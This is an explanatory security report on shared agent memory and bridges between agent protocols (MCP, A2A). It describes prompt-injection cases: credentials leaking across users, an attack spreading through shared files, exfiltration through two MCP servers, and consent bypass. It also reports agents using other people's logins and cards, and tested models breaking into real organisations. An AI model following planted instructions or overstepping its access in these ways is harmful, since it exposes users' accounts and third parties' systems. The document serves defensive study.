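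Giving agents a private store alongside the shared one did not help. They put about as many sensitive facts into the shared store as agents that had no private one. The model has to decide who should see a fact each time it writes to memory, and it often got this wrong even with the privacy instruction. A company that relies on the assistant to decide which notes finance and support may share should expect similar mistakes.

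The figures count a fact as exposed if it leaked in any of three runs, so they are higher than the single-run rate. They also count a fact as soon as it reaches a store that the wrong user's agent can read, even if it is never read. Because the benchmark clears the memory after each run, it doesn't measure what builds up over months.

### Other people's passwords

How much harm follows when an agent sees something it shouldn't? So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, separate three events: another user's credential reaches the agent's context (exposure, E), the agent acts with it (behaviour, B), and the other user's account changes (state, S). In their test environment, each event requires the one before it, so

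P(S) = P(E) × P(B | E) × P(S | B).

The experiments used AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users who have accounts for shopping, email, payments and other services. The researchers put all 763 of the users' past logins in one store. When an agent needed an app, another user's login for it was among the five retrieved notes 84.7% of the time. But agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

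The result changed sharply in a stress test where the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with a single login belonging to someone else, which appeared in memory as the user's own. Each of the seven models then used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of the 35. The agent becomes a confused deputy in this case without any attacker. Putting the user's own login back beside the wrong one cut misuse from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

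A test that checked only task completion would have missed some of this. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one of these, DeepSeek used someone else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user wanted.

Writing the owner's name into the note reduced misuse the most. With everything else the same, notes of the form "earlier session for Alice: logged into Gmail with…" led to misuse in 1 of 305 runs, compared with 92 when the name was missing. Small differences in wording had large effects. A tag with the owner's name at the end of the line eliminated Grok 4.7's misuse but reduced Sonnet 5's only from 31 runs to 28. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials also helped less, cutting DeepSeek's misuse from 31 runs to 13 and Sonnet's from 31 to 25.

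This protection depends on the name being right. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. With a different layout, those counts rose to 32 and 30. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes could presumably produce such a label. So and colleagues therefore recommend taking the owner from the authenticated session and treating the label as a second layer behind access control. Keeping passwords out of memory may be better still. Agents in AppWorld could always look up the user's own password, and storing passwords in memory did not improve their success rate or reduce costs.

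### Spread between private memories

Giving each user an assistant with a private memory prevents attacks from spreading through shared memory, but assistants still read files that other assistants wrote. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether an attack can spread through these files. An assistant reads a file containing hostile text, saves the attacker's goal in memory, and later writes it into an unrelated file. A colleague's assistant reads that file and does the same. The assistants have no shared memory store and never exchange messages.

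The main experiments simulated 36 workplaces and households with 3 to 12 people each, starting from one hostile file. The table shows how far the attack spread on average for each model.

| Model | Assistants that saved the attacker's goal | Runs with at least four successive transmissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 76% |

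In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile files, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running the two most susceptible models. A few popular files caused much of the spread. In one run, a single file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections, the last of them 41 time steps after an assistant wrote the file. Wiping an assistant's memory is therefore not enough, because a file still in circulation can reinfect the assistant.

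This version of the attack depends on a service that the attacker runs. The assistants sent their new files to the service, which restored the full hostile text in each one, so a company can block the mechanism by restricting where its assistants may send data. The search for a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna also took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of runs. Stronger models may make such attacks more expensive, but the Luna search had looked similarly unpromising at a comparable stage.

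A check before each write to memory looked promising. An ordinary classifier that tested whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones. The attack was not designed to evade the classifier, so an attacker who knew about the classifier might do better.

### Partitions and filters

The most direct remedy is to partition the store so that a support task can't search finance's records. When So and colleagues tried 54 combinations of note format, search query and retrieval method, another user's login turned up for 28.9% to 99.6% of the apps that tasks needed. Only partitioning by user removed the exposure completely.

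A company that wants some sharing can instead keep one store and filter records by owner. Lin and colleagues report that in one study with synthetic users, partitioning the store, filtering by owner and checking who owns the retrieved records could each block disclosure between users. The filter needs reliable owner labels. In AppWorld, a language model that tried to infer missing owners got 69% of them right, and none when the usernames were phone numbers. A filter built on such guesses stopped DeepSeek's misuse but left the agent with no retrieved notes in at least 44 of 60 tasks.

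The filter should also run outside the agent, where the model can't forget to apply it. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) puts it in a kernel, a layer of software beneath the agents. An agent may see a record m if

owner(m) = that agent, or policy(m) = "shared",

and the kernel treats a missing or malformed policy as private. With everything set to private, none of 450 tests exposed a record. But the owner in this rule is an agent. If support and finance use the same assistant, it owns both departments' notes and can see them all. The running example would need a rule based on the department that the assistant is working for, and the same assistant would have to identify itself differently for each.

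Even a sound rule can fail if the software doesn't apply it everywhere. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them built. They set out to prevent failures such as a support agent retrieving billing notes meant only for finance.

In one test, 24 agents were divided into four groups, one agent in each group wrote secrets, and searches for those secrets were run on behalf of every agent. A filter was supposed to exclude other groups' records, but 72 of the 164 searches that should have found nothing returned the secret. These searches used a key that covered the whole organisation, so the leaks show a fault in the filter rather than an agent exceeding its credentials. A separate test with different records found no leaks in 80 searches by outsiders, which is hard to reconcile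 with the first result.

A clearer fault appeared when agents fetched records directly by identifier. An agent with its own restricted credential could read another group's record, although the service's rules forbade it. The service identified the agent correctly but checked only that it belonged to the right organisation. The developers fixed this the next day, and the service then refused all 36 forbidden reads in a new test. The study has no comparison with other products, but developers have little reason to exaggerate faults in their own service. This fault suggests that a company should test every route to a record separately.

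### Tracing a note to its source

Partitions and filters control who can read a note, but not whether the note is true. In the March email attack, finance might be allowed to read the note about the supplier's bank account. To stop the payment, the system would need a record that the account number came from a stranger.

MemClaw can keep such a history. Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of four records, with each record linked to the one it came from, and recovered all 50 with the correct writers. Their test program supplied the links, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves the provenance it is given, but not that an agent summarizing a day's mail would record its sources correctly.

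Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, use provenance to decide what an agent may do. When an agent derives a new note from older ones, the system allows only those who could read all the sources to read the note. It also calculates a trust score from the note's ancestry, and ranks the notes an agent may read by

score = similarity to the query × trust.

Before a risky action, the system checks one last time where its notes came from. A note derived from an untrusted email can't support a high-risk action such as a payment, though other notes with imperfect histories may still support an ordinary answer.

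In 2,700 synthetic tasks, this system prevented every forbidden action in the group with poisoned memories. A plain shared store allowed 30.9% of them, and a system that checked each note's own labels without tracing its ancestors allowed 36.4%. An agent with no memory allowed 33.6%, so many of these failures probably came from the small model used (Qwen2.5-7B) rather than from the memory. The full system's advantage depended heavily on the final check. Without it, forbidden actions rose to 34.9%, even with the provenance records intact.

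Removing the permission filter had a less visible effect. Every observed attempt to read a forbidden record succeeded, but the share of tasks handled successfully rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.0%, so someone comparing the two versions by task success would have chosen the one without access control. The benchmark supplied correct labels for its sources, which a real company would have to produce itself. Each version ran only once.

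### Expiry, correction and deletion

An expiry date limits how long a bad note can do harm. Ding and colleagues observe that an old memory can override newer evidence when nothing marks it as out of date. If the assistant's notes from support email expired after two weeks, the March note would be gone by April. But the evidence for expiry is thinner than for partitions or filters, and Lin and colleagues warn that systems which keep the most frequently or recently used records may preserve an attacker's entry and discard legitimate ones.

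Correcting a note is also difficult. In MemClaw, a newer record can replace an older one that contradicts it, and this worked in all 90 cases where the service accepted both. But the service rejected 206 of 400 writes as duplicates before it could compare their contents. Some of those rejections came from repetitive test data, but others occurred because a correction can be worded almost identically to the original, as with "the supplier's account is A" and "the supplier's account is B". Replacing older records with newer ones would also help the attacker in the running example, whose false account number is newer than the true one, unless the system gives finance's records priority over notes from the support inbox.

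Deleting the original note may leave its contents in summaries that the agent wrote from it. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records these dependencies and deletes the summaries as well. More memories are lost when each summary covers more material. When the agent summarized whole conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories, compared with 3.8% when it summarized four messages at a time. A company that expects to remove bad notes later should therefore have its assistant write many small notes, each with few sources, and avoid combining support and finance material in one summary.

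## What goes wrong where a bridge joins two protocols or networks?

Suppose the company replaces its single assistant with two agents, one for support and one for finance, each with its own context, credentials and memory. Support staff still need to know about refunds, so someone writes a bridge that passes the support agent's questions to the finance agent and returns the answers. The bridge may be a short program with no language model in it, but text from an attacker's email can still get across, because the bridge can receive text as data and pass it on as an instruction.

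### MCP and A2A

The Azure DevOps attack passed through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, the program that runs the agent, called the host, connects to one or more MCP servers. Each server offers functions, such as reading mail or querying a database. The model picks a function, the server carries it out, and the result enters the model's context as text. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) reports that MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers build on, get more than 97 million downloads a month.

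The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and explains how to authenticate to it. Another agent can then send it a task and track the task until it succeeds, fails or is cancelled. A program called a conductor often coordinates the work. According to Zheng and Zhang, A2A does not specify how much authority an agent may pass on, when a user has to consent, or what anyone must log.

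In the running example, the support agent would read the inbox through an MCP server and send refund questions to the finance agent as A2A tasks. A stranger's text could then reach the finance agent in three steps.

1. The mail server returns a customer's email. In MCP this is a tool result, and the specification says that servers must sanitize tool outputs.
2. The bridge copies the email into the description of a new A2A task, so that finance can see what the customer wants.
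3. The finance agent receives a task from inside the company. It looks in the task description for its instructions, and finds the stranger's text there.

The bridge changed only the position of the text. An orchestrator can drop the record of where a text came from when it summarizes, and a bridge can drop it even when it copies every word correctly.

This problem is less severe in bridges between conventional web services, because their messages mostly consist of fields with fixed meanings. If a field is meant to hold an amount of money, the program will reject a paragraph of English. In agent protocols, almost any field can hold natural language, and therefore an instruction.

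### Two servers that each work correctly

A bridge can also join two servers that use the same protocol. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its main example from the security firm Snyk. An agent's host connects to two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to plain text. The user wants a summary of a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads a private file through the conversion server, and sends the contents to the attacker through the fetching server.

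Both servers worked as designed. One fetched a page and later sent a web request, the other read a file, and every message was well formed. Testing either server alone would have found nothing wrong, because the attack exists only in the sequence of calls.

Snyk recommends treating MCP servers as untrusted third-party code, testing them for familiar bugs and isolating them. Zheng and colleagues agree, but point out that this mainly limits the damage from a single bad server. In the example, the attack succeeded because several controls around the servers were missing. Text from the web could steer later actions. The host could use the network and the file system in the same task. The user's consent to a summary also covered reading a file and sending it out. The log recorded a series of valid calls, but not how they were connected. A separate consent request for the file read would probably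 have stopped the attack, if the user had paid attention to it.

The system needed a rule that text from the web must not be able to make the agent read a local file and send it elsewhere. But the developers of the fetching server don't know which other servers the host uses, and the developers of the conversion server never see the web page. The host is in the best position to enforce the rule, but MCP doesn't make the host or anyone else responsible for doing so.

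Commercial coding agents have had similar faults. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on three vendors' own code repositories. Meged found that one stage would approve a command because it looked safe, and a later stage would publish the output by default. Neither decision was unreasonable, but together they leaked secrets. Anthropic, one of the vendors, closed each specific hole, and Meged then found another way across the same boundary. Novee sells security testing and so benefits from such findings, but Anthropic paid bounties for them and Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score.

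### The composition safety principle

Zheng and Zhang call the missing property composition safety. It requires that security properties which hold for each protocol separately still hold when a bridge, proxy or other shared component joins the protocols. They adapt the principle from research on cryptographic protocols, where Cortier and Delaune showed in 2009 that secure protocols can become insecure in combination.

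One of the properties concerns delegation, the passing of authority from one agent to another. If agent A delegates to agent B, then

delegated(A, B) ⊆ original(A),

where original(A) is the set of things A initially had permission to do. If the support agent may look up refunds but not make payments, it can pass on the right to look up refunds and nothing more. For an A2A system joined to MCP, composition safety adds a condition:

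bridge compromised through MCP ⇒ for every A2A agent b, current(b) ⊆ original(b).

In other words, hostile text that arrives through an MCP tool must not leave any A2A agent with more authority than it started with.

*AgentRFC* describes three ways in which composition can fail. One is a cascade, where a weakness in one protocol causes damage in the other, as when an unfiltered tool result leads to excessive delegation. Another is a chain of servers, where a client connects to one server that passes its calls to a second. The client then relies on a server it did not choose and cannot check.

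The remaining pattern is consent bypass. Suppose the company requires a person to approve every payment an agent makes through MCP. If the bridge can turn the same payment into an A2A task, and the A2A side has no approval step, the payment goes through without approval. Zheng and Zhang classify this as a confused deputy, since the bridge uses legitimate authority for a request that the stronger protocol would have held for approval.

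In work they presented as preliminary, researchers built formal models of five combinations of protocols and checked 21 composition rules, 20 of which failed. Their later study, with more colleagues, covers more combinations and adds some tests on real software.

### How AgentThread searches for a bad state

The later study introduces AgentThread, a tool based on model checking. In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a state machine, which is a set of variables and the actions that can change them. The engineer also writes invariants, statements that should be true in every state the system can reach. A program called a model checker then tries the actions in every possible order and reports any sequence that makes an invariant false.

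A small model of the company's bridge might have three variables: whether a stranger's text has reached the bridge, what the finance agent will do at support's request, and how many of the bridge's actions appear in a log. The actions might be "read an email", "forward a task" and "grant a permission". One invariant could be that support never obtains more than a refund lookup. The checker starts from a clean state and applies the actions in every order the model allows. If some order leads to a payment, the checker prints the steps.

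AgentThread builds such models from the protocols' own documents, in roughly this order.

1. Researchers collect the specifications, data formats, examples and reference code for a protocol.
2. Software helps them extract each clause that affects behaviour or security, along with whom it applies to and whether it says "must", "should" or "may". It rejects a clause if the quoted text does not appear in the source. This produced 37 clauses for MCP and 17 for A2A.
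3. The researchers and their software turn the clauses into actions and invariants. If a clause has more than one reasonable reading, the model includes each reading as a separate possibility.
4. A compiler writes the model in TLA+, a language for describing state machines, and a model checker called TLC searches it. TLC checks each invariant separately, since it would otherwise stop at the first failure.
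5. Where possible, hand-written adapters convert the resulting steps into calls to a real SDK, to find out whether the software behaves as the model predicts.

The model separates actions that the protocol permits, accidents such as an expired token, and actions by an attacker. Some failures involve no attacker. In one MCP trace, for example, a session opens and closes normally, but the credential it used remains valid afterwards.

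AgentThread models a bridge by combining the actions of two protocols and the bridge itself in one state machine. It also gives the bridge a list of rights to read, write or use specific context, credentials, tools, consent decisions, delegations and logs. The bridge can forward a tool result to an agent only if it has the right to write to that agent's context. The attack in the two-server example requires rights to files and to the network.

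When the checker finds a failure, the trace therefore includes the rights that made it possible. This is probably the most useful part of the method for a company, which can't rewrite MCP but can often remove a right from its own bridge. For example, if the finance agent needs only a customer number, the company can remove the bridge's right to write whole emails into that agent's context.

### What the search found in single protocols

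The study covered MCP, A2A and three other protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents identify themselves to each other across networks, the Agent Communication Protocol is another standard for communication between agents, and the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents.

Zheng and colleagues paired five protocols with 11 security checks. Of the 55 combinations, they report 35 specification-level findings, 10 passes and 10 where the check did not apply or was not run. A specification-level finding means that the protocol's rules allow an unsafe sequence of events, not necessarily that anybody broke a rule. For example, the A2A model allowed an agent to pass on more authority than it had received, but A2A's specification sets no limit on delegation. The researchers count a failure as non-compliance only if the specification uses the word "must".

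They also ran 80 implementation tests: 64 on the protocols' SDKs, nine on combined systems and seven on three official MCP reference servers. Their main table lists 12 of the 35 findings as failures in both the specification and the software, and the other 23 as failures in the specification only. A separate summary of the tests lists several more as failures in both, including checks on consent and logging in ANP, so 12 may be too low. Some tests ran the software, while others confirmed from the source code that a protection was missing.

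The clearest non-compliance was in MCP. Its SDK passed on five hostile texts unchanged, despite the requirement to sanitize tool outputs. The three reference servers, which fetch web pages, query a database and read code repositories, also passed on every hostile text the researchers tried, so the non-compliance would remain even if the duty to sanitize fell on server builders rather than the SDK.

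It is less clear how a server would comply. A server that fetches web pages is meant to return what the pages say, and it cannot reliably filter out instructions. The requirement may lead bridge developers to assume wrongly that text from an MCP server is already safe.

### What the search found in combined protocols

The researchers wrote 43 security obligations for the combined systems, across eight models. The checker found counterexamples to 30 of them. A counterexample is a sequence of permitted steps that breaks the obligation.

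| Protocols joined | Obligations | Broken | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge leads to excess authority |
| MCP and MCP, in a chain | 7 | 5 | Injected text and trust pass along the chain |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | An action avoids the consent step |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The two sides define authority differently |
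| A2A and A2A, between organisations | 4 | 2 | Authority grows as it passes between them |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Text from a tool leads to a local action |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender delivers unsafe content |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent delegates too much |

ANP has the strongest built-in security of the five protocols, including verified identities and encryption, but these did not prevent the failures. A message from a verified sender can still be harmful, and the sender may still lack permission to delegate a task.

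The overall failure rate, 30 of 43 or about 70%, is hard to interpret because it combines two kinds of obligation and the paper doesn't report failures for each. Of the 43 obligations, 31 concern possible attack paths. The other 12 check that the bridge doesn't do things its rights forbid, such as inventing a login or hiding a record of delegation. Zheng and colleagues describe these 12 as positive controls, so they presumably expected them to hold. If all 12 did, 30 of the 31 possible attack paths were open, which would be close to the 20 of 21 in *AgentRFC*.

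The number also depends on which obligations the researchers chose to write. They looked for places where the protocols lack protection, and a different team might have written more obligations that hold or fewer that fail. The researchers warn against reading their results as an estimate of how common these failures are in practice, so a company can't infer from them that its own bridge has a 70% chance of being unsafe.

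The models are small, with only a few agents, tools and messages, and the search stops after 12 operations. The failures it found are still valid, since an attack that works with two agents usually still works when the company adds a third. But if a search finds nothing within those limits, a longer sequence might still break the rule. The models also join only two protocols at a time, because a third would greatly increase the number of states and make it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure. A company that connects its mail server, two agents and a partner's system could have problems that do not appear in any pair of them.

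A finding may also be a false alarm if the model allows something that the real protocol does not, perhaps because someone misread a clause. Tests on real software can rule this out, but the tests of combined systems covered only two of the eight combinations (chained MCP servers, and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol). The evidence for the other six comes only from the model.

### From an MCP tool result to A2A authority

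The combination of MCP and A2A is the closest to the company's bridge. In the model, an MCP tool's output goes to a conductor, which coordinates the A2A agents. TLC found the following trace.

1. An MCP tool returns text that an attacker has influenced. Nothing removes the attacker's instructions.
2. The conductor accepts the tool result. The model now marks the bridge as tainted, meaning that outside text can affect what it does.
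3. The tainted bridge causes an A2A agent's authority to grow beyond its original grant, which A2A's rules permit.
4. The action leaves no complete audit trail. MCP's logs cover what happens in MCP and A2A's logs cover what happens in A2A, but the bridge is outside both.

In the company's case, a customer's email might lead the conductor to give the support agent access to payments for the duration of a task. The MCP log would contain a successful mail lookup, and the A2A log would contain a delegation from a known conductor. An investigator might have trouble connecting a resulting payment to the email.

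Each protocol contributes one weakness. The MCP weakness lets the attacker's text reach an agent through a tool, but does not by itself increase the agent's authority. The A2A weakness lets authority grow too large, which an outsider could not cause through a tool without the MCP weakness. The bridge connects the two, so an attacker who can only write an email can affect who holds which permissions.

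The implementation tests reproduced the weaknesses separately in the MCP and A2A SDKs, but the complete sequence exists only in the model. The model also assumes that a language model can follow the hostile text, without estimating how likely that is. A real conductor might ignore most such attempts, or it could be ordinary code that assigns fixed permissions, which no wording in an email would change. The trace is therefore best read as a description of what the protocols fail to prevent.

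### Who is responsible for the bridge?

Zheng and colleagues also examined who is responsible for each protection and whether the software provides it. They wrote 35 responsibility records across four of the protocols and identified 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification assigns the responsibility but the SDK has no mechanism for carrying it out.

Of the controls that the researchers considered relevant to security, only ANP's identity check had both an owner and working enforcement. None of the protocols makes anyone responsible for securing bridges, including chained MCP servers, A2A conductors, and MCP tools inside a coding agent that uses the Agent Client Protocol.

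This makes such failures hard to report and fix. A researcher who finds a bug in one product can write to its developers. But in the two-server example, the developers of each server could correctly reply that their software works as intended, and the maintainers of MCP could say that the host's developers should have added a check. Each group could add a protection, but none controls the whole path. A company that writes its own bridge should probably assume that it is responsible for all of the bridge's security, since nobody else has accepted that responsibility.

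The study's tests used software that predates the major revision of MCP released on 28 July 2026. In *The New MCP Specification*, written for the network company Akamai before the release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri expected the revision to eliminate session hijacking at the protocol level, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication. Some of AgentThread's findings about MCP sessions may therefore be out of date.

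The question of who secures the bridge seems less likely to have been settled. Zavodchik and colleagues argue that the new design leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, similarly describes enforcement moving from the protocol to developers and endpoints, the programs at either end of a connection. If that is right, the security of a bridge between MCP and another protocol depends even more on the people who build it.

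### Protocol pivoting

The May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting* describes attacks in which the attacker enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gains capabilities available only through another. It gives three scenarios. In the first, which resembles the trace above, the attacker moves from MCP to A2A because an agent trusts whatever delegates to it. In the second, the attacker moves from A2A to MCP by impersonating an agent. In the third, the attacker plants text in one protocol that affects behaviour in another.

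The term reached the general press in October 2026. Infobae reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent security researcher who coined it, had spent five months finding such problems at organisations including JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies. The two cases with published severity scores are in tools from Google and Rapid7.

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases and other services. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests that the outsider could not send directly. The toolbox followed web redirects without checking where they led, so it could contact services on a company's internal network. The toolbox was a bridge between two networks, and an attacker could exploit it just by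 influencing a value that it used.

Google gave the flaw a high-severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The public record appeared on 30 July, more than two months before the October reports. Lutra Security's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) reproduces the record and credits Mohiuddin with the discovery. Google fixed the flaw by restricting the network addresses the toolbox could contact.

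The details of the score show how poorly such ratings fit bridges. Google rated the possible loss of confidentiality and integrity in the toolbox itself as high and the effect on other systems as none, even though the flaw's main danger is that it gives access to other systems. A reader can learn little from the score about what an attacker could reach through the toolbox, because that depends on the network where a company installs it.

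Rapid7's flaw scored only 2.7. It was probably in the company's Bulk Export tool, which Rapid7 calls an "open-source bridge" between its security data and AI assistants. The vulnerability-tracking site stack.watch lists a flaw in versions 0.2.5 to 0.6.1 of that tool, dated 25 September, and in the same month Rapid7 fixed the flaw Mohiuddin reported. A low score is plausible for a bridge with few rights, but the score alone is not enough to tell how much an attacker could have done.

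These cases only partly support the idea that attackers can pivot between protocols. Google's record describes a fault in one product, with a known owner and a fix, and does not mention A2A or a second agent. It shows that software built for agents can expose an internal network, but not that an attacker can gain authority in one agent protocol through another. That claim still rests mainly on formal models and described scenarios.

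A component that agents share with other systems can matter for security even if it doesn't use an agent protocol. SC Media reports that OpenAI's July 2026 security incident involved a shared package service, which supplies software to many machines.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* quotes him alongside Mohiuddin's findings. Vervier is right about the many scenarios that begin with an injected instruction. A company that already takes prompt injection seriously does not face a new kind of attacker.

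But Google's flaw fits this description less well. According to the official record, either a malicious prompt or an attacker acting directly could supply the value that triggered the redirect. The fix restricted where the bridge could send requests, so it protects the internal network even when a prompt injection succeeds. Knowing the route an attack takes through a bridge therefore helps a company decide what to change, whether or not that route deserves its own name.

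## How much does sharing widen the attack surface?

A company can roughly estimate how much sharing widens the attack surface by counting the routes from each source, where outsiders can write, to each sink, where harm can occur. To do this, it lists the sources and sinks in each department and multiplies the counts. The result is the number of combinations a reviewer has to consider, not the probability of an attack.

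### Counting paths

Suppose support has six sources: the public inbox, email attachments, the contact form, the website's chat window, product reviews and voicemail transcripts. Its three sinks are replying to customers, editing tickets and publishing help pages. Finance has two sources, supplier invoices and the reference text on incoming payments. It has four sinks: making payments, issuing refunds, changing suppliers' bank details and exporting records.

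If each department has its own assistant, text from support's 6 sources can reach only support's 3 sinks, which makes 6 × 3 = 18 paths. Finance has 2 sources and 4 sinks, which adds 2 × 4 = 8 paths, for a total of 26. If one assistant does both jobs, with no added inputs or tools, text from any of the 8 sources may influence any of the 7 sinks, and there are 8 × 7 = 56 paths. Of the 30 new paths, 24 run from support's sources to finance's sinks and 6 run the other way.

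This way of counting comes from taint analysis, a technique for tracing untrusted data through a program. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies it to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. It describes a program by its sources S, its sinks K and its sanitizers N, the steps that make data safe. A flow exists if data can get from a source to a sink without passing a sanitizer. The figure of 56 is the count when N is empty. That is a sensible starting assumption for an assistant that mixes both departments' text in one context, though some paths may be closed, for example because a person approves every payment.

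### The general case

If two subsystems have s₁ and s₂ sources and k₁ and k₂ sinks, sharing an agent adds

(s₁ + s₂)(k₁ + k₂) − s₁k₁ − s₂k₂ = s₁k₂ + s₂k₁

paths. In the running example this is 6 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 30. The number is largest when one side has many inputs from outsiders and the other has many powerful actions. In an extreme case, one department only reads outsiders' messages and the other only acts on instructions from staff. If they have 6 sources and 4 sinks respectively, there are no paths at all while they are apart, and 24 once they share an agent.

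For n equal subsystems, each with s sources and k sinks, the total goes from nsk to

(ns)(nk) = n²sk,

so sharing multiplies the number of paths by n. Five departments with 4 sources and 3 sinks each have 60 paths apart and 300 together.

Companies usually add departments one at a time, which makes the growth easy to miss. When one more department joins n others on a shared agent, it adds (2n + 1)sk paths. A tenth department of the same size would add 19 × 12 = 228 paths, compared with 12 if it had its own agent. Adding a tool has a similar effect, since a new finance tool adds 2 paths if finance has its own assistant and 8 if it shares one with support.

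### Letting one action through

The company also has options between 26 and 56 paths. Suppose it keeps two assistants but lets support's assistant trigger one finance action, placing a refund in a queue for finance to approve, and lets nothing pass back to support. Support's six sources can now reach one finance sink, which adds 6 paths and brings the total to 32.

| Arrangement | Within support | Within finance | Support to finance | Finance to support | Total |
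|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assistants | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| One finance action open to support | 18 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 32 |
| One shared assistant | 18 | 8 | 24 | 6 | 56 |

Support probably needs some answer from finance. If finance's assistant answers in free text, finance's two sources can reach support's three sinks and the total rises to 38. If it can answer only "paid" or "not paid", the reply can't carry an instruction and the total stays at 32. A stranger might still learn from the reply that a particular refund exists, which the count doesn't include.

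### How often an attacker gets to try

The number of paths does not depend on how much hostile text arrives. Suppose each hostile item has a probability p of steering the agent into a harmful action, and that items succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of m items succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p at 1%, 10 items give a 9.6% chance and 100 items give 63.4%. The attacker passes even odds at the 69th item.

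Sharing an agent raises m, the number of hostile items the agent reads, for the finance team. If finance receives 10 hostile items a year and support receives 100, finance's own assistant has a 9.6% chance of taking a harmful action. A shared assistant reads all 110, and if any of them can trigger a finance action, the chance rises to 66.9%, even though neither department receives more hostile mail than before.

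A more resistant model lowers p, but an attacker who can send mail in bulk can make up for that. At 0.1% per item, 1,000 items give a 63.2% chance of at least one success. Defences around the model have the same limitation. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, four defences cut the success rate of injections against a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%, which would still give an attacker a 35% chance of at least one success over ten independent attempts.

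All these figures are illustrative, and their weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. An attacker who sends the same text a hundred times is largely repeating one experiment, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again. Outcomes can also be correlated because every attempt faces the same model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this month's version resists every item, and otherwise each item succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate per item is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 items succeeds falls from 63.4% to 43.4%.

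Attackers can also learn, which works in the opposite direction. Someone who sees a message fail can rewrite it, so p may rise with practice. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it, so successes come in clusters. The formula is more useful for understanding why volume matters than for predicting a company's losses.

### Failures with a common cause

Giving each department its own assistant removes the 30 new paths, but both assistants may still fail for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components that people expected to fail separately. For example, support and finance might have separate assistants that run on the same model, behind the same filter, set up by the same contractor. The path count is 26 because no text passes between the assistants, but an attacker who discovers which wording gets past support's assistant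 can use the same wording in an invoice to finance.

The same problem affects layers of defence. If two independent filters each miss 5% of hostile items, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If the company uses one filter twice, the second pass catches nothing new and 5% still get through. Filters from different vendors probably fall in between, since they may share training data or an underlying model. If two such filters each miss 5%, including the same 1% because of a shared weakness, and their other misses are independent, the pair misses about 1.2%, nearly five times the figure for independent filters.

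The common cause can also extend beyond one company. In an SC Media commentary, the co-founders of AIUC point out that businesses deploy agents built on similar models and connected to similar systems, so an incident at one is a warning to many others.

### Three AI companies and one evaluation partner

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported that their models had attacked real organisations during tests. All three had used Irregular, a firm that measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its tests place a model in a simulated network and ask it to break into a fictional target. In some tests, the machines had internet access that the AI companies did not expect.

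Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had exploited a real website because its domain matched a fictional target's name. Meta made its own disclosure a day later. In Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, a Meta spokesperson says that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access. In September, Anthropic added an incident from January that its July review had missed. It occurred in an evaluation built by the same partner, which SecurityWeek identifies as Irregular.

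These three companies are competitors that shared a contractor but no agent, so a path count for any one of them would have shown no connection to the other two. No outsider had planted instructions for the models, so the incidents are evidence about common causes, not about injection paths.

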